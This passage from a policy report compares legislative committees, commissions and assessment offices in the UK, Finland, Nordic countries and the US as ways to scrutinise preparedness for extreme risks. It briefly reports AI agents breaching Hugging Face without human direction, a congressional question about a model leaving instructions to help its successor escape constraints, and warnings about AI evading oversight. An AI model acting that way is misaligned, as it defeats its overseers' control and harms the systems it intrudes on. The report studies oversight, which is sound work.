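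Responsibilities also move between departments. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whose post was by then split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. A letter takes far less time than an inquiry, but the minister can answer it without facing follow-up questions.

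### Joint committees

A joint committee has members from both chambers, which must both agree to create it. Many joint committees are permanent and cover a subject that involves several departments, which makes them a better fit for extreme risks. The nearest British example is the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. Six MPs and nine members of the House of Lords attended its meeting on 13 October 2025, including Lord Sedwill, a former Cabinet Secretary (the country's most senior civil servant).

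Lord Harris chairs the National Preparedness Commission, a British body that promotes readiness for major crises. He told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that something within Parliament had to keep governments working on resilience, and that the committee could do this if the parliamentary authorities gave it the resources (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025)). The committee already covers a very wide subject. In the same session, its members asked about defence lessons in schools, military spending, elected mayors and the care of ageing infrastructure.

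A joint committee can also examine AI without considering catastrophe. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain redress. These are proper subjects for a human rights committee, but a legislature with one or two committees looking at AI may wrongly assume that one of them has covered loss of control.

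### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, credit two members with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo and Martti Tiuri, with building a cross-party majority for it. The committee was temporary until 2000. The Constitutional Law Committee had voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, but the full parliament approved the change by 96 votes to 73. Opponents argued that ordinary committees could look ahead as part of their normal work, and that a committee with no bills or budgets to consider did not belong in a parliament.

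The Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament has 17 members, four clerks and a research budget of about €70,000 a year. Its counterpart in government is the Prime Minister, according to the parliament's publication *Committee for the Future*. The government presents a report on the country's long-term future at least once in each four-year term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply.

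The committee can include resolutions in that reply. Once the full parliament has approved them, the government reports every year on what it has done in response. The resolutions stay in force after elections, until the committee withdraws them. Many are so general, and involve so many ministries, that they are hard to monitor. The reply also tends to reach the chamber at the end of the term, when members have little time to debate it.

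Members spend more of their time on projects they choose themselves. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee issued 76 publications on subjects from gene technology to local democracy. It is also parliament's body for assessing technology, so it could take up engineered pathogens or advanced AI at any time. Koskimaa and Raunio's account of its work up to 2019 describes no inquiry into extreme risks or emergency plans. The government reports it had answered were about topics such as an ageing population, carbon neutrality and the future of work.

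Finland's experience during Covid-19 suggests that a country can be good at foresight and still have gaps in its plans. Captain Juha Ravanti, the Finnish defence attaché in London, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that no single body had the authority to run the response, and that at least five ministers at a time had appeared on camera. Finland's Committee for the Future had existed for 27 years by then, but its job did not include checking the chain of command. A committee on preparedness would need to check this.

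The committee has little influence mainly because it rarely works on bills. Only one of the 82 formal statements it issued on government business between 2000 and 2018 dealt with legislation. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said few members had time for its long reports. The researchers conclude that the committee can be seen as a "harmless sideshow" and that it has survived partly because it threatens no one.

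They also found some evidence of indirect influence. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee, and one of them, Jyrki Katainen, said it had shaped his political priorities. But parties may have given seats to people whose careers were already advancing.

To remedy this, the committee could comment routinely on the long-term effects of bills. That would give it more say in ordinary politics, but its members might then divide into government and opposition, as members of other committees do. Paula Tiihonen, a former general secretary of the committee, argued against that kind of change in *Revamping the Work of the Committee for the Future* (2011). She judged the committee's powers adequate and advised keeping its character as a think tank.

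### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Some legislatures employ researchers to assess technology instead of asking members to do it. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A board of senators and representatives from both parties supervised the office, which had well over 100 staff at its height.

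Congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment for studies, and its staff spent months on each one. The studies usually set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress. One, published in 1979 at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described the likely effects of nuclear war. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own archive, contrasts its work with that of two other congressional bodies. The General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service answered members' questions quickly, but neither went as deeply into technical matters.

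Early on, the office's directors and its board disagreed about who should choose its subjects. The second director, Peterson, wanted to set a broad agenda. The board resisted, and he left after barely a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests. That kept the office useful to the committees but made it harder for staff to investigate a danger that no committee had yet thought of.

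In the mid-1990s the Republican leaders of a new Congress wanted to cut spending and shrink the federal government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties, and critics had raised similar objections before the office existed. Congress stopped the office's funding, and it closed on 29 September 1995. The 1972 Act remained law, so legislators could have revived the office by voting money for it.

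Instead they rebuilt part of its work elsewhere. From 2002 the General Accounting Office, soon renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), ran a series of pilot assessments at Congress's direction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). Even so, Congress went without a dedicated team for about as long as the old office had existed. In January 2019 GAO set up a full science and technology team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100, according to doc.surf's *Office of Technology Assessment*.

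A later study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended further strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a science adviser's office for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the study did not evaluate bringing back the old office, because Congress had already been building up GAO. The study therefore does not show whether the replacement is as good as the original.

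An assessment office can explain how an engineered virus might spread. It works best when a committee uses its findings to question a minister about the vaccine stockpile, because the office cannot do the questioning itself.

### Commissions in Norway and Sweden

A commission brings in people from outside the legislature, a model also used in the American proposals of 2026. Norway's government of the Labour and Centre parties set up the Total Preparedness Commission soon after taking office, and Harald Sunde, a former chief of defence, chaired it. The commission had been working for two months when Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

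In its June 2023 report, whose title means "Now it is serious", the commission found that Norway had a good starting point but needed to improve considerably. It wanted official advice to households to cover the most severe crises, including which scenarios to prepare for and how many days people might have to manage alone. It also called for stronger local and regional preparedness, closer Nordic cooperation, and emergency planning courses for leaders in business and voluntary organisations.

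Emilie Enger Mehl, the minister who received the report, said that the last review of civil preparedness as a whole had been in 2000. A commission can pull together work that departments normally do separately, but Norway had gone 23 years without one. Ministers also decide what happens to a commission's report. They sent this one out for public consultation, and the commission could not make them adopt any of it.

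Sweden's Defence Commission gives politicians a much larger part. The government appoints representatives of the parties in parliament, most of them sitting members, and the Ministry of Defence supplies the secretariat. The representatives meet ahead of the government's multi-year defence plans and try to agree on what the country should prepare for. In a 2017 report on civil defence, they proposed that Sweden should be able to cope with three months of serious disruption during a security crisis, including a period of war, and that households should be able to look after themselves for a week.

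Parties that have negotiated a target are more likely to vote for the money to meet it, even after a change of government. A target such as three months also gives a later committee something definite to check. But members who helped to write a plan may be reluctant to expose its faults, so parliament still needs someone else to scrutinise it. The commission also starts from the danger of armed attack. An accident at an AI company could disable some of the same services without a war, and planners might not be thinking about it.

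### A commissioner for extreme risks

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, a permanent, independent official who would report to parliament instead of to ministers. New Zealand already has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an office that dates from 1986. That commissioner serves five-year terms, can require people to supply information, and investigates how well public bodies do their work. Ministers do not have to follow the commissioner's advice.

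A five-year term is longer than New Zealand's three-year parliaments, so a commissioner could return to the same plan after an election. The office could also build expertise that members of parliament, with many other duties, would struggle to acquire. But while an environment commissioner can measure whether a river is getting cleaner, a commissioner for extreme risks would mostly have to judge plans for events that had never happened, and a government could more easily dismiss those judgements as opinion.

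Governments may also resist creating such an office. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. The government instead chose to have the UK Resilience Academy convene short-term expert groups, perhaps twelve over three years. Lord Harris told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the groups would be useful but could not replace a standing body, because threats interact and each group would look at only one topic. He preferred something like the independent committee that checks the government's progress on climate change, and said that no government likes having someone else assess its work.

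### Informal cross-party groups

Legislators can also organise themselves without going through their chamber. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the Prime Minister to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories could not make ministers produce the analysis behind that reply.

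A more organised group, such as the AI safety caucus in the US House of Representatives, can hold meetings and invite experts, but it still cannot compel anyone to attend. It may also depend on outside organisations for staff, which lets critics question who sets its agenda. It is probably most useful for showing that members of several parties want a formal inquiry.

### Attention or memory

People often say that temporary committees attract attention but then disband, while permanent ones retain what they learn but gradually lose influence. The Norwegian and Irish cases support the claim about temporary committees. Norway went more than two decades between general reviews, and Ireland's committee was worried enough about being disbanded that it used its first report to ask for permanent status.

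The evidence on whether permanent committees lack direct influence is mixed. Finland's committee is permanent and has little direct influence, but the Commons business committee is also permanent, and it sent ministers a detailed list of demands within five weeks of its first hearing. The difference may be due more to their duties than to their age. The Commons committee examines a department's spending and policy, while the Finnish one works outside the ordinary legislative process. These are only a few cases from different political systems, and it is too early to know whether British ministers will act on the demands.

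Permanent bodies can also be abolished. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had 23 years of accumulated knowledge, by withholding one year's funding. The office's habit of offering options instead of recommendations did not save it, which suggests that avoiding controversy is not enough protection. Finland's committee is somewhat more secure because parliament would have to change its standing orders to abolish it.

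A legislature can combine the two approaches by setting up a temporary committee to examine preparedness in depth and naming in advance the permanent committee that would inherit its papers and follow up on its recommendations. It could also adopt the Finnish rule that resolutions stay in force across elections. Continuity matters more for extreme risks than for most subjects, because the members who approve a stockpile may retire long before anyone needs it.

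The table compares the usual form of each body, though individual parliaments differ.

| Body and case | Who creates it | Who sits on it | How long it lasts | What it can compel | Staff | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary inquiry committee: Ireland's AI committee | One or both chambers | Legislators | Until it finishes its work or the parliament ends | Usually witnesses and papers | A few clerks and advisers | Nobody remains to follow up |
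| Permanent departmental committee: the Commons business committee | A chamber, under its standing orders | Legislators | Roughly as long as the department | Witnesses and papers | Small permanent team | Misses risks that cross departments |
| Joint committee: the UK's national security committee | Both chambers | Members of both | Often permanent | Usually witnesses and papers | Small permanent team | Has too wide a subject for its resources |
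| Committee for the future: Finland's | Parliament | 17 legislators | Permanent since 2000 | Government reports on approved resolutions | Four clerks | Has little connection with bills or budgets |
| Technology assessment office: the US office | Law | Researchers, under a board of legislators | 1972 to 1995 | Little; it advises committees | Over 100 at its height | Depends on requests and yearly funding |
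| Expert commission: Norway's | Government | Mainly people from outside parliament | One or two years | Little; it relies on cooperation | Temporary secretariat | Ministers control what follows |
| Party commission: Sweden's | Government | Party representatives | Meets for each planning round | Little; it relies on cooperation | Ministry secretariat | Members may defend a plan they helped to write |
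| Commissioner: the New Zealand proposal | Law | One independent official | Fixed, renewable terms | Information, if it follows the environment model | Its own office | Ministers can ignore the advice |
| Informal group: the UK superintelligence letter | Any interested members | Legislators from several parties | While interest lasts | Nothing | None, or outside help | Cannot make anyone answer |

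## The choice before the US Congress: select committee, joint committee or commission

In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress and outside experts proposed several new bodies to deal with AI: a select committee in one chamber, a joint committee of both, and a commission that would include outsiders. A group of House members also formed an informal caucus. Congress could instead keep its current structure and order the executive to assess the risk, as it did in 2022. An engineered pathogen made without AI would probably fall outside the work of the proposed bodies.

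### How Congress divides the subject

Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies and subjects, and extreme technological risks involve many of both. *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists 15 committees involved in AI policy, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The table shows the main committees that would matter if an AI model escaped or an engineered virus spread.

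| Part of the problem | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models and setting standards | Commerce, Science and Transportation | Science, Space and Technology |
| Disaster response and the security of civilian networks | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Outbreaks of disease | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security |
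| Secret intelligence about threats | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Military response | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The guide's 15 committees do not include the Senate health committee, which would be one of the most important in an outbreak. A list of committees that deal with AI can therefore leave out committees that deal with extreme risks.

When committees' responsibilities overlap, officials can spend weeks preparing for separate hearings without anyone in Congress examining the whole plan. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of September 2001, found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees.

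On 9 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a subcommittee he chaired was investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The subcommittee deals with disaster management, and its parent, the Senate's homeland security committee, oversees both FEMA's department and the agency that protects civilian networks. That makes the subcommittee a reasonable place to ask whether the government could have contained a worse attack. But the government's centre for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in the Commerce Department, which a different Senate committee oversees, and intelligence about hostile states using similar agents would go to a third committee.

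Other legislators were questioning OpenAI separately. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman about the breach on the same day as Hawley. A month earlier, House Democrats had sent the company 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They were in the minority and could not compel answers. Hawley could rely on his parent committee, whose chair can issue subpoenas without the other party's consent. But his party loses control of the Senate in January 2027, so a Democratic chair will decide whether the investigation continues.

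The House Homeland Security Committee already has a subcommittee on emergency management and technology, which deals with FEMA, weapons of mass destruction and threats to health security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The subcommittee could examine plans for responding to an engineered pathogen without any reorganisation. Loss of control over AI would be harder for it to examine, because CAISI answers to other committees.

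### A select committee in one chamber

A congressional select committee brings together members of several committees to work on one subject. House Democrats Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed an AI select committee with their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, around the start of September. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan Senate version on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same two weeks later.

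Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He listed national security, biotechnology, energy and financial markets among the subjects it affects. His proposed committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them. His letter did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction, the points on which existing committees are most likely to object.

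The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Axios, made a more practical argument. This member thought the most extreme warnings about AI were wrong but still supported a select committee, because it would spare other members' staff from studying the subject at length (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But if the staff who oversee FEMA never learn how an AI model might escape, they will find it hard to judge whether FEMA's plans would work.

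In November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed the two candidates for Senate majority leader to create a select committee on AI. He said Congress had not made enough progress since Democrats formed an AI working group three years earlier. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", although he hoped both parties could agree on measures against catastrophic risk. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

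House Democrats had a similar argument after they won the chamber in 2018. They created a Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, although Frank Pallone, who was about to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, thought the existing committees could do the work. The House gave the new committee no power to issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. It published a long plan in 2020 and ended when Republicans took over the House in 2023. An AI committee on the same terms could draw attention to gaps in preparedness, but it would need another committee's help to make a company or agency answer its questions.

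### A joint committee

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a joint select committee. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* concentrates on automated AI research and development, in which AI systems design and train their successors. It calls the potential threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also supported a joint committee, for the broader reason that AI affects so many parts of life.

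The worry about automated research is that AI systems could improve faster than people can check them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. According to a summary of their letter by IFP, a Washington think tank, they believed that their companies were close to fully automating the research and that this would pose serious risks. If they are right about the timing, a committee would need to report within months.

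Congress sets the size, powers and timetable of each joint select committee. In August 2011 it gave a joint committee of 12 members, six from each chamber and six from each party, less than four months to agree on a plan to cut the federal deficit. Both chambers would have had to vote on the plan without amending it, and senators could not have blocked the vote by prolonging debate. Despite its strong powers and short deadline, the committee produced no plan because its parties disagreed about the substance.

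The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, lasted much longer. It had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both, which joint committees can rarely do. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members could build knowledge of a secret and technical subject over many years, and officials knew which committee they had to inform.

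Few other legislators were in a position to challenge the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee became a strong supporter of nuclear power and often pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop it faster. In 1974 Congress decided to break up the commission, which had been promoting nuclear power while also regulating its safety. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

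AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies build the models, and CAISI tests some of them but does not regulate them. A joint committee on AI would therefore depend on the companies for much of its information, and its members might grow close to them instead of to an agency. Congress could reduce that risk by letting other committees keep their powers over AI, but it would then lose some of the benefit of having one committee in charge.

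The 9/11 Commission recommended that Congress either create a joint intelligence committee, modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, or give a single committee in each chamber control over both intelligence policy and funding. Congress adopted many of the commission's proposals for executive agencies but made much smaller changes to its own committees.

### A commission

Zoë Baird, who advised the Commerce Secretary in the Biden administration and is now a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, prefers to start with a commission. Its members would be leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security; former officials; independent experts; and people from public interest groups and the private sector, including AI developers. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) suggests six months for the initial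 report.

The commission would consider what the federal government should be able to do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird also wants it to say what emergency action the government could take in the meantime. This is the part closest to preparedness, because the commission would have to find out what powers already exist.

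Baird cites two precedents for a commission that builds agreement quickly after a sudden change. In one, a congressional commission proposed after the Cold War that the intelligence agencies turn to emerging threats such as international terrorism. Baird says most Americans did not understand that threat until years later. If so, the commission showed good foresight, but that was not enough to prevent the attacks of September 2001.

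Her second precedent, the 9/11 Commission, had ten members, five from each party, none of them serving in government. It could issue subpoenas, and it held public hearings. Within five months of its report, Congress had passed a law reorganising the intelligence agencies. But the commission investigated an attack that killed almost 3,000 people, and the victims' families campaigned for the commission and its recommendations. A commission on AI would be responding to the Hugging Face breach and a set of warnings, which may not be enough to make both parties compromise.

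The 9/11 Commission was also slow by Baird's standard. Congress created it fourteen months after the attacks, and its final report took another twenty months. Baird points out that a private task force at the Markle Foundation, which she ran at the time, took six months to produce a blueprint for sharing intelligence and gave the commission a head start. A private group can work quickly from public information, but it cannot demand an agency's classified emergency plans.

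In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired its 15 members, who included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission published its final report in March 2021, and Congress put some of its recommendations into the annual defence bills. It focused mainly on competition with China, so it is a better precedent for getting proposals into law than for examining whether the country could survive an AI emergency.

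Critics also objected that the commission included companies that sold AI to the government. A privacy group sued the commission over its closed meetings and unpublished records, and a federal court ruled that open-government laws applied to it. Baird's plan would give AI developers seats too. Developers have information that nobody else has, but Congress could get it by calling them as witnesses, without giving them a vote on the findings.

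### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and lead the Senate 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, they will chair the committees and hold most of the subpoena power.

They will still need other people's agreement for some of the proposals.

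| Proposal | How Congress would create it | Whose agreement it would need |
|---|---|---|
| House select committee | House rules or a House resolution | A majority of the House |
| Senate select committee | Senate resolution | A majority of the Senate, or 60 senators if opponents prolong the debate |
| Joint select committee | A resolution of both chambers, or a law | Both chambers, and the President if by law |
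| Commission with legal powers | Normally a law | Both chambers and the President |
| Assessment by the executive | A law, if it is to be binding | Both chambers and the President |

A House select committee would be the easiest to create, because House Democrats could do it alone. A commission would be harder because Senate Democrats, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republicans to end debate, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in either chamber needed to override a presidential veto. But President Trump might accept a commission, even though his administration has opposed binding rules on AI safety. In his first term he signed the defence bill that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

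George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer, the co-chairs of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched it on 19 November without needing anyone's approval. Smalley reports that they plan to bring developers, officials and independent experts together to brief members after AI security incidents, and to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees contribute to bills. Moran is a Republican, and in a divided Congress the caucus's most useful contribution may be its Republican members.

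By early December Democratic leaders had not said whether they would create an AI committee. Jeffries, whom House Democrats have nominated for Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen on 1 December, has not given his view. Lieu, who proposed the House committee, will chair the Democratic caucus, the party's organisation in the House (Figueroa and Miranda, in *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems*).

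Several of the likely chairs have their own plans for AI. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. They could reasonably argue that a new committee would delay work they are ready to begin.

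On 3 December Jeffries announced a lighter arrangement for another subject, a task force to coordinate several committees' investigations of alleged corruption in the Trump administration (IBTimes UK's *Hakeem Jeffries Launches 'Largest-Ever' Trump Corruption Task Force*). A similar group for AI would leave the committees' jurisdictions unchanged, but it would need Republican members for its findings to outlast the next change of majority.

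The House will decide on its select committees in the rules it adopts in January. Each permanent committee then submits a plan for its investigations, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. The Homeland Security Committee could use its plan to commit to examining preparedness for extreme risks, whatever the House decides about AI.

Congress may not otherwise put preparedness first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts legislators' promised investigations under ten headings, including AI companies, computer chips, data centres and surveillance, but emergency planning is not one of them. Voters did not clearly ask for it either. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's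 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). However, the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

### Ordering the executive to assess the risk

Congress took a different approach in December 2022, when it included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in the annual defence bill. The Act is not limited to AI, so it covers more of the range of extreme risks than any of the 2026 proposals.

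The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to follow the risk assessment with a strategy, added to federal emergency plans, for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe. The department must then test the strategy in an exercise and recommend to Congress what else the country should do to prepare.

RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline for a report. It found that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The assessment addresses the first duty but not the others, because it analyses hazards and does not plan how to feed people when the electricity has failed. To check compliance with the rest of the Act, a committee could ask the department for the strategy, the date of the exercise and the recommendations. The Act times the exercise from the completion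 of the strategy, so a late strategy also delays the exercise.

When Congress orders the executive to report, officials can draw on secret intelligence and the knowledge of many agencies. But they are partly judging their own readiness, and Congress has to notice when a report is late or missing. The order works best when one committee is responsible for checking the report.

Newer bills would require more frequent information about AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do research on their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a bill about AI systems that might develop their own objectives. Either bill would help Congress learn of a danger sooner than a report every ten years would. But both subjects differ from preparedness, since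 CAISI could track a model's abilities accurately while FEMA still had no plan for the model's escape.

### Objections to acting quickly

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the outgoing House, has objected that emergency legislation on AI would make the United States lose its race with China. President Trump has also warned that burdensome regulation could put the country behind. The objection has some force against a bill that would make developers stop work or wait for a licence, especially if Chinese developers faced no similar rule. But it has little force against an inquiry into preparedness, because asking FEMA how it would restore electricity after an AI-enabled attack does not slow any developer down.

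Some people who share Johnson's concern about competition draw the opposite conclusion. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, warned at a House roundtable in April that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on the main national security concerns. Baird argues that China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI, which would make an agreement possible. Her argument depends on what China does in the future, so it is less certain than the point that preparing for an emergency need not slow research.

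Another objection is that Congress has tried special groups before and passed little. The Senate's 2023 working group led to a report that focused on funding. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force issued a report whose principles included regulating AI sector by sector and incrementally (CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024)). A year later House Democrats formed a party commission, which planned to meet throughout 2026 (Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025)). At the April roundtable Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards.

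Luján answers that informal groups helped members learn about AI but could not carry out sustained oversight. That is true, but a select committee's bills would still face long debates in the Senate and a possible veto. The case for a select committee is stronger if its main job is to examine preparedness, because it can find out that an agency has no plan and embarrass the agency into writing one without passing legislation. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, emphasizes staff instead and argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment.

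Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame secrecy for part of the earlier failure. In 2023 Schumer held nine private forums at which technology executives met senators, and the Senate released no full record of them. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the public never understood the proposals or why they were needed. Secrecy was probably not the main cause, since Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and bills on many other subjects have failed after open hearings. But other committees and later Congresses cannot check what was said in a closed meeting.

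Some Republicans and industry allies also distrust the people giving the warnings. Interest surged in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether he was working with campaign groups, and Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Luján's letter took a more useful approach, urging Congress to examine such warnings seriously without assuming that every prediction will come true. A committee on preparedness could follow that advice by starting with the July breach, which OpenAI has acknowledged, and asking which agency would have taken charge if Hugging Face had failed to stop it.

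## Setting the terms of reference

The terms of reference for a body examining preparedness define what it may examine and set the deadline for its report. The chamber usually settles the outline for a temporary committee in the motion that creates it. Permanent committees in the House of Commons choose their own inquiries within a standing remit and publish detailed questions when they call for evidence.

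Experts read the questions in the terms of reference to decide whether to submit evidence, and clerks use them to choose witnesses. An official who does not want to answer a question can point out that it falls outside the terms of reference.

### Which events to include

A committee that examines one technology has time to understand it properly. Its members can hear from the same specialists more than once and learn to recognise evasive answers. But they are likely to miss gaps in preparedness that aren't specific to that technology. An inquiry into AI alone might find that nobody had a plan for an escaped model but miss that hospitals had too little generator fuel.

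A broad remit, like those of the two House of Lords committees on risk planning and national resilience, is better for finding a shortage of generator fuel, because generators matter in many kinds of emergency. But it leaves less time for each risk. Britain's register has 87 standalone risks, so even a committee that held forty hearings would have less than half a hearing for each. Such a committee is most likely to overlook capabilities that only one hazard requires, such as the ability to find every copy of an AI system.

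A committee could examine two hazards that strain different parts of the state. Loss of control over AI would mainly test legal powers and technical staff, while an engineered pathogen would test laboratories, hospitals and stocks of medicine. A weakness that appeared in both cases would probably affect preparedness for other hazards too.

The terms must also settle whether the inquiry covers accidents, misuse or both. An inquiry into misuse examines the work of the police, the intelligence agencies and the companies that screen orders for DNA, and may have to take much of its evidence in secret. An inquiry into accidents examines how developers and laboratories test their work and report mistakes. Covering only one of the two makes the inquiry more focused.

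Responders may not know at first which kind of event they are dealing with. An unexplained outbreak could be natural, a laboratory accident or an attack. In the Hugging Face breach, no person had told the AI agents to break in, but the company still had to deal with a persistent intrusion. A committee confined to hostile states and criminals would have had to leave that case out. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. If a service that mostly watches hostile people is considering this risk, a committee has little reason to separate hostile people from other causes when it examines the response. It could still separate them when it examines prevention, because securing a laboratory has little in common with testing an AI model.

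### How severe an event must be

California's legislators put numbers on catastrophe in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on safety disclosures by major AI developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

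- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An incident that killed 51 people would score only 3 out of 5 for deaths on the British register's scale, where the top band starts above 1,000. California's SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of more than 50, so an incident in which nobody died could qualify. The Californian definition applies only if an AI model was involved, whereas British officials score an emergency by its harm, whatever the cause.

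The low figure makes sense for SB 53 because it determines which dangers a company must assess and disclose, and companies can act early. If a committee on extreme risk used the same figure, it would have to cover many events that ordinary emergency services can already manage. The register's top band is also unsuitable because it has no upper limit, so a committee that covered "anything scoring 5" would treat 2,000 deaths and 2 million deaths alike.

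Officials use a scale that stops at 5, but a committee could ask them to extend it in the same fivefold steps. The scores above 5 that follow are an extrapolation.

| Score | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 5, with an upper limit | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 |
| 9 | 625,001–3,125,000 |

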